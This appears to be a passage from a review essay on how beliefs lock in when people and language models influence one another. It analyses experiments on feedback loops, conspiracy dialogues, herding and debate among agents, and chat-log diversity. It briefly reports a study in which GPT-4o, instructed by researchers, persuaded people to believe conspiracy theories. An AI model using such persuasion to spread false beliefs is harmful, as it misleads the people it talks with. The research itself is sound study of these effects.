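In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) placed an AI system between two sets of people, in experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, people briefly saw 12 faces and judged whether the group looked more sad or more happy on average. The right answer was "sad" half the time. The first set of participants labelled the faces "sad" in 53 per cent of cases, and an AI system trained on their answers did so in 65 per cent.

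The system amplified the bias because it was trained to predict people's answers. Suppose people call some ambiguous sets of faces sad 53 times in 100. A system would then match the most answers by saying "sad" every time. This exaggerates the majority, as happens when the newcomers each ask three residents about the well.

New participants then made their own judgements, saw the system's answer and could change their minds. Their share of "sad" answers rose from about 50 to 56 per cent. They switched about a third of the time when the system disagreed with them, compared with about a ninth when another person did. The system had less effect on people who believed its answers came from a human. So its influence came partly from its reputation and partly from its greater bias.

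In another task, an accurate system made people more accurate, so the harm came from the system's errors rather than from listening to a machine in itself.

Passing from people to the system and back to people thus increased the bias from 3 points to about 6. Glickman and Sharot did not train a new system on the second group's answers, so they didn't measure the effect of a second round. The bias couldn't keep doubling for long, because nobody can say "sad" more than 100 per cent of the time, and a clearly happy face would be evidence against that answer for both people and systems. A full test would have to retrain the system several times, include faces with an obvious expression, and let people decide how much to consult the system. In these sessions, the system's answers appeared whether or not anyone had asked for them.

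### Conversations that weaken false beliefs

An AI system can also present evidence that a person's friends might not mention. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model made by OpenAI, then argued against the theory in three rounds of written conversation. Other participants discussed an unrelated subject with the model.

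Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and about a quarter of the believers ended up below the midpoint of the scale. The effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

These beliefs had seemed immune to evidence, yet a conversation of a few minutes weakened them. One reason may be that the model answered each person's own arguments, which a general leaflet can't do. But about three quarters of the believers still leaned towards their theory afterwards. Lock-in is also a property of groups, and the experiment treated people individually, without recording whether they told their friends what they had learned or how the friends reacted.

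Later experiments examined why the conversations worked. In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand varied the model's instructions and found that the effect disappeared when the model had to persuade people without factual evidence. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 955 people, telling some that they were talking to an AI tool and others that they were talking to a human expert. Belief fell by similar amounts in both cases. The facts seem to have mattered more than any special trust in machines. In the face experiment, by contrast, people had little evidence beyond a quick impression.

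The same technique can spread false beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory. A version without the usual safeguards raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version produced similar results. Participants who heard the case for the theory also trusted AI more afterward than those who heard the case against it.

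In the same study, the model became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when the researchers told it to use only accurate information. A second conversation, in which the model corrected its earlier claims, reversed the new beliefs. But those beliefs were only minutes old, and participants had not yet repeated them to anyone or heard them back from friends.

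## Experiments with populations of language models

Language models are convenient for testing theories of lock-in because researchers can run a group of them for hundreds of rounds, read every message and start again from the same point, which they cannot do with the people of a town. In these experiments, an agent is a language model instructed to play one member of a group. Its belief is whatever it states, or the probability it gives to a statement.

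### One hundred agents and an authority

Qiu and colleagues tested their hypothesis on 100 agents, all simulated with GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. Each agent held an opinion of fewer than ten words on one of four topics from r/ChangeMyView. One topic was whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, every agent consulted an "authority", simulated with the same model, and then restated its opinion. The instructions described the authority as an expert, but it drew its views from the agents' own opinions.

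A larger model, GPT-4.1, rated each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme stances. In the Ginsburg run, opinions started in two clusters with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds they clustered around 0.9. The group ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four topics, and Qiu and colleagues found the same pattern in eight runs. None of the four questions has an agreed answer, so the runs could show convergence but not false consensus.

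The prompts account for part of this result. The authority was instructed to choose one belief "out of all existing beliefs", which favours copying over compromise. The agents were instructed to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the topic a complex issue. Both instructions push opinions away from the middle of the scale, so it isn't surprising that the groups finished near the extremes. The models didn't always follow the instructions, since the authority often blended several opinions into a new one and "a nuanced trade-off" survived as a stance.

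Copying alone can also produce agreement. Suppose 100 agents are split evenly between two opinions, and in every round each agent adopts the opinion of another picked at random. One opinion disappears by chance after about 140 rounds on average. These agents don't express confidence or count anything twice, so a loss of diversity over 200 rounds doesn't show that double counting caused it. The model's own leanings are another possible cause, since GPT-4.1-Nano played every participant. If groups with opposite starting majorities ended at the same extreme, the model's view of Ginsburg would explain the outcome better than the loop does.

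The paper also describes the authority as reading all the opinions and broadcasting one summary, but in the published transcripts it answers each agent separately after seeing that agent's opinion and five others. One agent thought that pride had cost Ginsburg her legacy. It learned only that the authority saw "resilience and dedication" in her decision, and it reversed its view at once, although its instructions gave it only "slightly elevated trust" in the authority. Another agent thought that staying on had been selfish. The authority wrote of a balance between duty and resilience, but the next prompt presented the agent's own opinion as the authority's, perhaps because the answer was badly formatted. The agent then cited the authority's "confirmation". Ana made the same mistake with her notebook, though here the cause was probably a software fault.

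A more basic limit is that the agents received no evidence about Ginsburg after the start, whereas agents in the trust-matrix model take a new reading every round. The simulation therefore didn't test whether the final opinions would resist new evidence, a question Qiu and colleagues leave to future work. They could have tested this by giving the agents relevant facts after round 200 and comparing their responses with those of agents who had never consulted the authority.

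### Recommending songs

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues gave each agent something of its own to judge. They adapted the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which Salganik, Dodds and Watts had people choose among unfamiliar songs and showed some of them how often others had downloaded each song.

Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. The researchers ran the experiment with 13 models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5, using 168,480 agents in total. For each model, 1,440 agents chose without knowing what others had done. Eight groups of 720 agents saw how many recommendations each song had received from earlier agents in their group, with the titles in random order. Eight more groups of 720 also saw their own group's counts, but with the most popular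 titles at the top. Because no song is objectively the best, the researchers compared each group's recommendations with those of agents of the same model that chose alone.

Every model favored songs that others had already chosen. Hashemi and colleagues measured how far each group's recommendations departed from those made independently, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of shares are identical. On average, the models' divergence was about nine times the human figure when titles were in random order and about four times when they were ranked by popularity. In the ranked groups, GPT-5's divergence was close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B's was more than eight times as large. For all 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents in a ranked group predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did.

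The researchers also tested whether groups corrected themselves, by comparing the song rankings from the first and second halves of each run with the independent ranking. In 15 of the 16 human groups, the second-half ranking was closer to the independent one. When people saw the songs in random order, the average correlation with the independent ranking rose from 0.63 to 0.77. Among the model groups, some rankings moved closer and others moved away, and the average change in the ranked groups was close to zero.

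One reason may be that popularity determined which songs the agents read. If 720 agents each pick four of 48 titles at random, every song gets about 60 readers. When most agents pick the favourites, few read the rest, and a good song that nobody reads can't gain a recommendation. The doctors who abandoned a treatment faced the same problem. Letting each agent pick twelve titles instead of four reduced both the divergence and the differences between groups, which is consistent with this explanation, although the main patterns remained.

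The comparison with people is rough because people listened to the songs, downloaded them instead of recommending them, and chose how many to try. Hashemi and colleagues call for a matched experiment with people and note that errors might still have been corrected in longer runs. They also found that models that scored higher on a general capability index followed the crowd less, with a rank correlation of −0.85 in the ranked groups. The less susceptible models still didn't reliably correct their errors.

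### A belief that outlives its support

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, looked for hysteresis, meaning that removing a belief takes more pressure than preventing it would have. Their agents ran on Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, and considered claims about the next day's temperature in Boston. The model could not check these claims, and the researchers could make them less plausible by changing the stated temperature.

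They first measured how one agent responds to its peers. The prompt stated how many of the agent's ten peers had accepted a claim and that the others hadn't given an opinion. The agent's chance of accepting the claim rose steeply around a threshold, which for a plausible claim was three expert peers or about nine unreliable ones. Instructions about the agent's character had an even larger effect. A "credulous" agent accepted any claim after a single endorsement, while a "hardened" one never accepted anything.

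The researchers then placed 30 agents on a network and made some of them zealots, who never gave up the belief. They raised the share of zealots from zero until the belief took over, then lowered it back to zero. The belief stayed at full strength after the last zealot had gone.

A simple rule shows how a belief can lock in. Suppose an undecided agent accepts a claim once six in ten of its neighbours believe it, and a believer drops it only when fewer than two in ten do. If every agent is a neighbour of every other, about 60 per cent of the group must be zealots, who believe the claim regardless of their neighbours, before anyone else accepts it. If the zealots then become ordinary believers, nobody drops the claim, because all their neighbours still believe it.

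The gap between the path up and the path down was widest for the least plausible claim, with an area of 0.25 compared with 0.07 for the plausible one. If only the zealots believed a claim until it took off, these areas would correspond to take-off at roughly 30 and 7 per cent zealots. The implausible claim was thus much harder to establish, yet the group kept it after the zealots had gone. When the researchers repeated the experiment with another model, Mistral 7B, they found a similar gap for the implausible claim and none for the plausible one.

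Banerjee and Moghaddas conclude that a consensus is far harder to remove than to establish, but they showed only that withdrawing support doesn't remove it. No agent argued against the claim and the agents received no thermometer readings, so we don't know how much opposition would have removed the consensus. The result still fits the definition of hysteresis, since keeping the number of zealots low would have prevented the belief, while removing it would take active opposition. However, the belief may not survive new evidence, such as the next day's weather.

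### Agreement on false claims

The weather claims had no known answer, but most of the statements in *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) did. Of the 45 statements, 15 were true, 15 were popular falsehoods, such as the claim that goldfish have a three-second memory, and 15 were unsettled. Dhayalkar tested eight models with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

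In each exchange, the model saw a conversation in which it had already stated a probability, say 20 per cent. It was then shown a peer's figure, say 80 per cent, and gave a new one. Dhayalkar computed the new figure from the probabilities the model assigned to each digit. If models averaged opinions, the new figure would always lie between the two old ones. Depending on the model, it fell outside that range in 22 to 68 per cent of exchanges. The models also changed their figures when no peer had spoken, so the peers weren't the only cause. Counting only the changes that went against this drift, 4 to 38 per cent fell outside the range.

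Small shifts add up when agents keep talking. Dhayalkar ran groups of 12 live agents for eight rounds. He also simulated groups of 10,000 for 30 rounds, using a function fitted to the measured exchanges instead of the models themselves. The table compares the groups' final beliefs with the average shift in two agents' beliefs after one exchange.

| Model | Shift on true claims (points) | Shift on false claims (points) | Groups came to believe false claims |
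|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +22.9 | +24.8 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +10.0 | +9.6 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +0.3 | −7.0 | No |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +6.9 | −2.5 | Yes |
| Gemma 3 4B | +10.2 | −1.5 | Yes |
| Gemma 2 9B | +10.7 | −4.0 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +18.7 | −8.8 | No |
| Mistral 7B | +5.0 | −8.4 | No |

In groups of the two smallest models, average belief in a claim drifted upwards by about the same amount whether the claim was true or false. It ended at the same level whether it started at 30 or 70 per cent. These groups therefore fail a rough version of the counterfactual test, since they would have believed the claim whether or not it was true. Llama's groups also ended at much the same level wherever they started, but their average belief rose for true claims and fell for false ones. This is the closest result to convergence on the truth in these experiments, although the information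 about which claims were true came from the model's training and not from new evidence.

Dhayalkar describes the outcome as "collective delusion" and as confident agreement, which fits the smallest models better than the others. The live groups of Qwen 7B and Gemma 3 4B ended fairly sure of false claims, at 73 and 79 per cent respectively. Mistral's groups ended at 47 per cent, which is not a clear rejection.

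He also suggests that designers check a model's drift on known falsehoods in pairs before using it in a group. Qwen 7B and Gemma 3 4B would have passed that check based on the averages in the table, since their pairs drifted slightly downwards, but their groups drifted up. The average weights every combination of starting beliefs equally, whereas interactions in a group involve only combinations near its current beliefs. For example, a model might lower the belief of two agents who are both at 95 per cent and raise that of two who are both at 50. In a group that starts at 50, only the rise would occur. Running a small group is therefore a better check.

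The cause here is a bias that the agents share, as the readers of distorted news did, and that acts repeatedly as they talk. Unlike in the trust-matrix model, the group receives no evidence that it could neglect, and the agents don't become overconfident by adding up one another's precision.

### Whether the network matters

Dhayalkar varied how tightly the simulated networks were connected and found that connectedness explained essentially none of the variation in a group's final average belief. In the live groups, changing the network moved the final belief in false claims by at most 11 points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82. He concludes that network-based theories do not hold for language models.

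The finding conflicts less with those theories than he suggests. In DeGroot's averaging model, if everyone's total influence is equal, the group's average never changes, so connectivity affects how fast people agree but not where they end up. Averaging does fail to explain another result. It predicts that a group that starts 40 points higher will finish 40 points higher, but groups of the two smallest models finished in the same place despite that difference. Golub and Jackson's condition concerns individuals with lasting influence, which the measure of connectivity doesn't capture.

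Banerjee and Moghaddas, by contrast, found that the network's structure affected how far a claim spread. They compared networks in which agents had the same number of neighbours on average. Claims close to the point where spreading fails reached 67 per cent of agents in clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours tend to know each other, and 43 per cent in nearly random ones. Suppose an agent needs two believing neighbours to be convinced. If agents sit in a circle and each hears the two nearest agents on each side, two adjacent believers can convince the next agent, and the claim can spread around the circle. In a random network, two believers seldom share a neighbour, so the claim stops spreading.

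The two papers can both be right because their agents receive different information. Dhayalkar's simulated agents see the view of one random neighbour per round, so they never receive the same view from several neighbours at once, and clustering has little effect. Banerjee and Moghaddas show each agent how many of its neighbours agree. Their experiments also start with a few believers and many undecided agents, whereas all of Dhayalkar's agents start with an opinion. The network's layout may therefore matter in systems whose agents see a count of votes.

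### Committed minorities

A few agents with fixed beliefs might correct a group's false belief. Dhayalkar fixed up to 10 per cent of his simulated agents at 95 per cent belief in the claim. This moved the group's average final belief by at most 15 points, but it often prevented consensus as he defines it. For Qwen 3B, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 91 to 17 per cent.

He says that stubborn agents fragment the group, but some of this effect comes from how he measures it. He counts a consensus when the standard deviation of beliefs is below 12 points. If 10 per cent of agents are fixed at 95 per cent and all the others are at 40 per cent, the standard deviation is 16.5 points, so the run doesn't count as a consensus even though nine in ten agents hold the same belief. If the measure includes the stubborn agents, it can't distinguish a fragmented group from a united one with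 a few dissenters.

Minorities have been more successful on questions with no correct answer. According to Hashemi and colleagues, *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) found that groups of models spontaneously developed shared conventions and collective biases, and that committed minorities could shift the norms of a whole population. No evidence favours one convention over another, as with which side of the road to drive on. A minority that overturns a convention changes which choice is advantageous, which is a different task from overcoming a model's own drift on a factual claim.

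### Entrenchment in one model's reasoning

Some of the hardening of beliefs may happen before agents interact. He et al. applied their Martingale Score, a slope that measures how strongly a model's starting belief predicts the change in that belief, to six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. Each model reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. GPT-4o read each stage of the reasoning and rated the belief expressed there from 0 to 1.

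| Task | Average score when reasoning alone | What counts as the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket | 0.037 | What later happened |
| Opinions from r/ChangeMyView | 0.103 | Nothing agreed |
| Whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper | 0.086 | The conference's decision |

When the models reasoned alone, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and prompt. If a score of 0.1 held at every step, a lean would grow by about 60 per cent over five steps. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall, with an average score of 0.072 compared with 0.075 when they had no special instruction. In debates about forecasts, by contrast, no score differed clearly from zero.

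The true figures are probably higher than the measured ones because the judge, GPT-4o, makes errors. If it rates a starting belief too high, the next rating will tend to be lower, which looks like a move against the model's lean. If such independent errors caused a tenth of the variation in the starting ratings, a perfectly rational model would score −0.1. Ratings by other judges, including two people, had correlations of 0.72 to 0.88 with GPT-4o's, so some error of this kind is likely.

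However, a positive score can also come from a model that begins too cautiously. If it says 60 per cent when what it knows justifies 80, it should become more certain as it thinks. Accuracy can help distinguish this from entrenchment. He and colleagues compared Martingale Scores with Brier scores, which measure the average squared distance between a stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better and a constant answer of 50 per cent earns 0.25. In forecasting, setups with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than 0.25, and those around 0.04 did worse. This supports entrenchment as the explanation for forecasts, although it is a correlation across setups. He and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't demonstrate the link for the conference decisions, and the r/ChangeMyView questions have no outcomes against which to measure accuracy.

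Drift doesn't always continue. In *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B answered the same multiple-choice question many times in a row while seeing its earlier answers. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Starting with a few answers that the model had given independently removed most of the early shift. The levelling off shows that the probabilities had stopped moving in a predictable direction, but not that the model had settled on the right answer, because the proportions in a Pólya urn don't move in a predictable direction either.

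### Debate between copies of a model

In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again, and a vote decides the result. Developers hope that discussion will correct mistakes. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved in *Debate or Vote* that, under certain conditions, discussion leaves each agent's expected correctness unchanged.

They model an agent's belief as a tally of points for each possible answer. The agent answers at random in proportion to its points, then adds a point for every answer it sees, including its own. Suppose five identical agents each start with six points for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. On average, three of the five answers are right, and the expected belief after the first round is

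(6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 0.6

A lucky round raises an agent's belief in the right answer and an unlucky one lowers it, but its expected value does not change. This process is a Pólya urn with five balls added at a time. The theorem requires that an agent's belief in the right answer equal the average belief of the agents it hears, including itself. Identical agents that all hear each other meet this condition. An agent whose belief is below that average would improve on average, and one whose belief is above it would get worse.

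Unlike debate, voting makes the five agents more accurate. If they vote on their first answers, the majority is right 68.3 per cent of the time. If they debate for one round before voting, this falls to 67.5 per cent, because they have all seen the same answers, which were right or wrong partly by chance, so their errors are no longer independent.

In the tally, debate also moves a group towards lock-in. After ten rounds each agent has 60 points instead of 10, although none has learned anything about the question. An outside fact worth one point would have had a weight of 1/11 before the debate, but has a weight of 1/61 after it. The agents are double counting, as Ben did when he became too sure of his table. Debate in this model therefore makes beliefs harder to correct without making them more accurate on average.

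Choi and colleagues tested groups of five agents on seven sets of questions, ranging from arithmetic to professional medicine. The table gives average accuracy when every agent saw all the others' answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

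Qwen's gap between voting and debate comes from arithmetic. Without arithmetic, a plain vote and two rounds of debate both scored about 73 per cent. On arithmetic, a vote scored 99 per cent, a single agent 81 and a three-round debate 67. A score below the single agent's is hard to reconcile with debate being neutral on average, so debate seems to have done harm in that case. In a group whose agents played different professions, debate did slightly better than voting on the medical questions.

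Debate stops being neutral if correct answers carry more weight than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues had agents keep any correct answer they gave, which raised Qwen's accuracy to 83 per cent after five rounds. But this required someone outside the debate to know which answers were correct. A practical substitute, in which agents adopted the previous majority answer 30 per cent of the time, reached 76 per cent, slightly less than a vote without debate.

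Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, used confidence instead. Each agent rates its confidence in its answer from 0 to 10, and answers with higher ratings count for more. In the example with five agents, if right answers have a weight of 1.2 and wrong ones 0.8, the expected belief in the right answer rises from 60 to 63 per cent in one round. If the weights are swapped, it falls to 57. Confidence therefore helps only when it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and Zhu and colleagues note that models often sound sure when they are wrong. So they trained the agents, rewarding right answers and confidence that matched accuracy. On six sets of reasoning questions, they report better results than with either ordinary debate or voting.

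Their other proposal is to start the debate with more varied answers, which changes the starting point but leaves the later process neutral. They prove that this helps if the chance of success never falls as the number of different answers rises. That assumption can fail, for example when seven of ten sampled answers are right and the other three are wrong in different ways. The most varied set of five then contains all three wrong answers and only two right ones, so the share of right answers drops from 70 to 40 per cent. Variety helps when the right answer is rare. If one answer in ten is right and the other nine are wrong in the same way, a varied set of five raises the share of right answers from 10 to 20 per cent.

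### Conditions the experiments leave out

These experiments reproduce several features of the formal models, including early choices with lasting effects, thresholds, and a shared bias that grows with repetition. The trust-matrix model predicts lock-in when evidence arrives steadily and claims of confidence grow as agents pass them on. None of the experiments combines these two conditions.

| Experiment | New evidence during the run | What agents pass on | Known right answer |
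|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | None | Short opinions | No |
| Hashemi and colleagues | Each new agent reads four songs | Counts of recommendations | No |
| Banerjee and Moghaddas | None | Number of believers | No |
| Dhayalkar | None | Probabilities | For 30 of 45 claims |
| Choi and colleagues | None | Answers | For most questions |
| Zhu and colleagues | None | Answers and confidence | Yes |

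The song experiment comes closest to testing resistance to evidence, because every new agent judges some lyrics for itself. But each agent acts only once, so none could grow more certain over time.

Most of the agents were also small models. Hashemi and colleagues, who tested the widest range of models, found that more capable ones followed the crowd less. They expect susceptibility on simple tasks to fall further, but say that harder tasks and social pressure could raise it again. But in Dhayalkar's groups, Qwen 7B came to believe false claims while the smaller Qwen 3B didn't.

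The wording of messages can also strongly affect a group's final beliefs. Dhayalkar ran simulated groups that differed only in whether their messages were neutral, assertive, hedged or long-winded. For Qwen 3B, changing the wording moved the final average belief by 43 points on average and by as much as 85. A result from one set of prompts may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves under another.

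Finally, many of the runs were short. The live groups in Dhayalkar's experiment talked for eight rounds and most of the debates lasted two to five, which may be too short to tell a lasting belief from one that is slowly fading. In MacNeil and Sherif's experiment, for example, the moderate planted belief was still strong in the fourth generation without plants but had largely faded by the eighth.

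## Records of real use and of science

None of the experiments with language models retrained a model on conversations it had influenced, so they left out half of the loop between people and chatbots. In ordinary use, the loop can be complete, because developers keep replacing models with versions trained on newer human data. Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of this loop in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. These people used a mirror site instead of ChatGPT.

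They tested the predictions that the subjects people raised would become less varied over time and that the trend in variety would turn downwards whenever a new version replaced an old one.

### From conversations to a tree of concepts

Llama 3.1 8B listed the concepts in each conversation, separately for the user's messages and the chatbot's answers. In an example from its instructions, a user asks what "reality shifting" is and whether any government has studied it. The lists for this user contain "reality shifting" and "government", and also related ideas the user never mentioned, such as "conspiracy theory" and "spirituality".

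The whole dataset yielded about 5.4 million concepts. A second model placed each concept in a 256-dimensional space, close to concepts with similar meanings. A clustering program then grouped neighbouring concepts and kept combining the groups into larger ones until a single cluster held everything. The result is a tree with specific concepts at the tips and general ones near the root. GPT-4o-mini picked out the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Qiu and colleagues call these concepts value-laden and use only them in their main analysis.

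They also removed 97,809 conversations that began with the same 75 characters as more than 75 others, since most of these probably came from software using the site as a free service.

### Lineage diversity

To measure variety, Qiu and colleagues take pairs of concepts at random and find the smallest cluster that contains both. Two concepts that share a small cluster are closely related. If the tree contains T concepts and the smallest shared cluster contains S, the lineage diversity is

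D = 1 − log(average of T/S) / log T

The score is 1 if no two concepts are related and 0 if everyone mentions the same concept.

Suppose a tree has 100 concepts in ten clusters of ten, and four users mention taxes, tariffs, prayer and abortion, one concept each. Taxes and tariffs are both in the economics cluster, so T/S is 100/10 = 10 for that pair. The other five pairs share only the whole tree, so T/S is 1 for each. The average over the six pairs is 15/6 = 2.5, and D is 0.80.

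| Concepts mentioned | Average of T/S | Lineage diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes, prayer, abortion, elections | 1 | 1.00 |
| Taxes, tariffs, prayer, abortion | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| Taxes, tariffs, wages, prayer | 5.5 | 0.63 |
| Taxes, tariffs, wages, pensions | 10 | 0.50 |
| Taxes, four times | 100 | 0 |

In a tree as big as the real one, a pair of unrelated concepts adds 1 to the sum, while a pair that repeats one concept adds 5.4 million. If even one pair in a thousand is a repeat, the score can't exceed about 0.45, however varied the other pairs are. A war or an election that many people ask about at once could therefore lower the score considerably.

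### Trends and changes of slope

The results supported the first prediction for GPT-4 but not for GPT-3.5-turbo, the cheaper model. Over the year, the value-laden diversity of users' messages fell with GPT-4 and rose with GPT-3.5-turbo. Qiu and colleagues suggest that users may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but they doubt that this explains such a large difference on moral, political and religious subjects.

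A regression kink design tested the second prediction. It fitted one curve to the period before a switch and another to the period after, then compared the slopes where the two meet. The method relies on most other influences, such as the growing popularity of chatbots, changing gradually. A sudden change of slope on the day of the switch would therefore suggest that the new version caused it.

The data covered three switches, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5-turbo. The slope of the main measure decreased at all three. Diversity didn't necessarily fall each time, because the slope also decreases when a rise slows down. With GPT-3.5-turbo, value-laden diversity rose over the whole year even though its slope decreased at both switches.

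Qiu and colleagues repeated the tests with five other measures. Some included all concepts instead of only the value-laden ones, and others measured variety differently.

| Test | Main measure | Five other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Trend over the year, GPT-4 | Fell | Mostly fell |
| Trend over the year, GPT-3.5-turbo | Rose | Mixed |
| Slope at GPT-4's switch | Turned down | Broadly the same |
| Slope at GPT-3.5-turbo's first switch | Turned down | Turned down on all five |
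| Slope at GPT-3.5-turbo's second switch | Turned down | Clearly down on only one |
| Change in individual users after switches | Fell, but not significantly (p = 0.07) | Fell on all five, significantly on two |

If the site attracted different people after a switch, the topics in the other rows could change even if no individual's interests did. For the last row, Qiu and colleagues therefore followed heavy users and estimated how the variety in each person's conversations changed with the number of switches so far, allowing for time, language, conversation length and other factors. The regression for the main measure covers 181 people.

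All six estimates were negative, but only two were statistically significant, with p-values of 0.030 and 0.035. Neither would pass a standard correction for running six tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.008. Because the six measures overlap, that correction is too strict, but the six negative estimates are also weaker evidence than they would be if the measures were independent. Qiu and colleagues call the support for their second prediction moderate.

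They also found that heavy users raised a narrower range of subjects as they used the chatbot more, while light users raised a wider range. They suggest that light users who find the chatbot unhelpful stop using it, and that newcomers keep discovering new things to ask. Learning to use a chatbot could therefore hide or outweigh some narrowing.

### Other explanations for the changes

A new version differs from the old one in many ways. It may write better code, refuse different requests or give longer answers, and each of these can change what people ask. A sudden change of slope would therefore show that the new version had an effect, but not that training on users' opinions caused it. To test that, researchers would need to compare the new version with an equally capable one trained without the newer human data.

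News can also change suddenly. If an election campaign began in the same week as a switch to a new version, the campaign's effect could look like the new version's. Running the test on many dates when no version changed would show how often the slope changes for other reasons.

Another reason for caution is that the results became stronger when Qiu and colleagues put the suspected automated messages back in. A program that sends thousands of similar requests has no beliefs for a chatbot to entrench, so changes in how people used the site can produce the pattern the hypothesis predicts. The filter doesn't catch every case, since it keeps any template that appears in 75 or fewer other conversations.

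Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as early-stage and acknowledge that they aren't certain why the drops occurred and haven't ruled out every alternative explanation. As a better test, they propose experiments in which a browser extension alters a chatbot's answers for some randomly chosen users. They say AI companies could run larger experiments on their own chatbots.

### Subjects and opinions

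Even a well-established fall in lineage diversity would not show what users believe. If half of a hundred users wrote "taxes are theft" and the other half wrote "taxes pay for civilisation", their score would be 0, as if they all agreed, because both statements are about taxes. A hundred people who took all their opinions from the same chatbot could score close to 1 by asking about a hundred unrelated subjects.

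The score also doesn't depend on whether any belief is true, or on whether evidence would change it. Loss of diversity is an ambiguous sign of lock-in even when researchers measure opinions, as they did in the same paper's simulation. Here the evidence is even less direct, because subjects can change without any change in opinion.

Chat logs could still support a closer test. Researchers could choose a mistaken belief that many users shared and find the date when strong evidence against it became public. They could then compare how quickly heavy and light users stopped repeating it. This would measure resistance to evidence directly, although heavy users might differ from light ones for other reasons.

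### When different models give the same answer

People who doubt a chatbot's answer can ask another company's chatbot. This helps only if the second model doesn't make the same mistakes. Suppose two chatbots estimate a quantity equally well, but their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging the two answers then reduces the variance of the error by only 10 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if the errors were independent. A user who treats the second answer as independent is counting some of the same evidence twice.

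Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar different models' answers are. They took 100 open-ended requests from WildChat, such as for a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They examined 25 models in detail. They used a program to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists using cosine similarity, a score that is close to 1 when two answers mean nearly the same thing.

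The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models made by Alibaba produced the same motto word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river, though Jiang and colleagues also described a smaller group of answers that compared it to a weaver.

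These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar any two reasonable answers to the same request would be. As a rough reference point, Jiang and colleagues gave only the scores of randomly paired answers, mostly to different requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison by measuring pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest average between two models. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in the same language and at about the same length.

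Some similarity remains after this correction. In one of the original tests, 61 per cent of the pairs of answers a model gave to the same request scored above 0.8. Among pairs with different ideas, 20 or 32 per cent did, depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues identified the ideas.

They also relabelled the metaphors about time by content. The river appeared in 81 per cent of their own 750 answers from 15 newer models. In 2,150 answers shared by the original researchers, 90 per cent used the river and only 3 per cent used weaving. The description of two groups was wrong, mainly because the river was even more dominant than it suggested. But time was an unusually favourable example, because its answers were among the least varied of the twelve topics they tested.

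Neither study compared the models with people, who have described time as a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of the answers they received. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish whether the hivemind is real.

Some rewordings of the request that asked for unusual answers also reduced the share of the most common idea from 48 to about 35 per cent of classifiable answers, although the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly increase. Users or developers can therefore reduce some of the sameness without retraining the model.

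Similarity between models' metaphors is limited as evidence about lock-in, mainly because a metaphor can't be false. Accurate models should give similar answers to factual questions, so high similarity there would be worrying only where the models were wrong. Correlated errors on questions with known answers would be better evidence that consulting a second chatbot adds little.

### AI and the range of science

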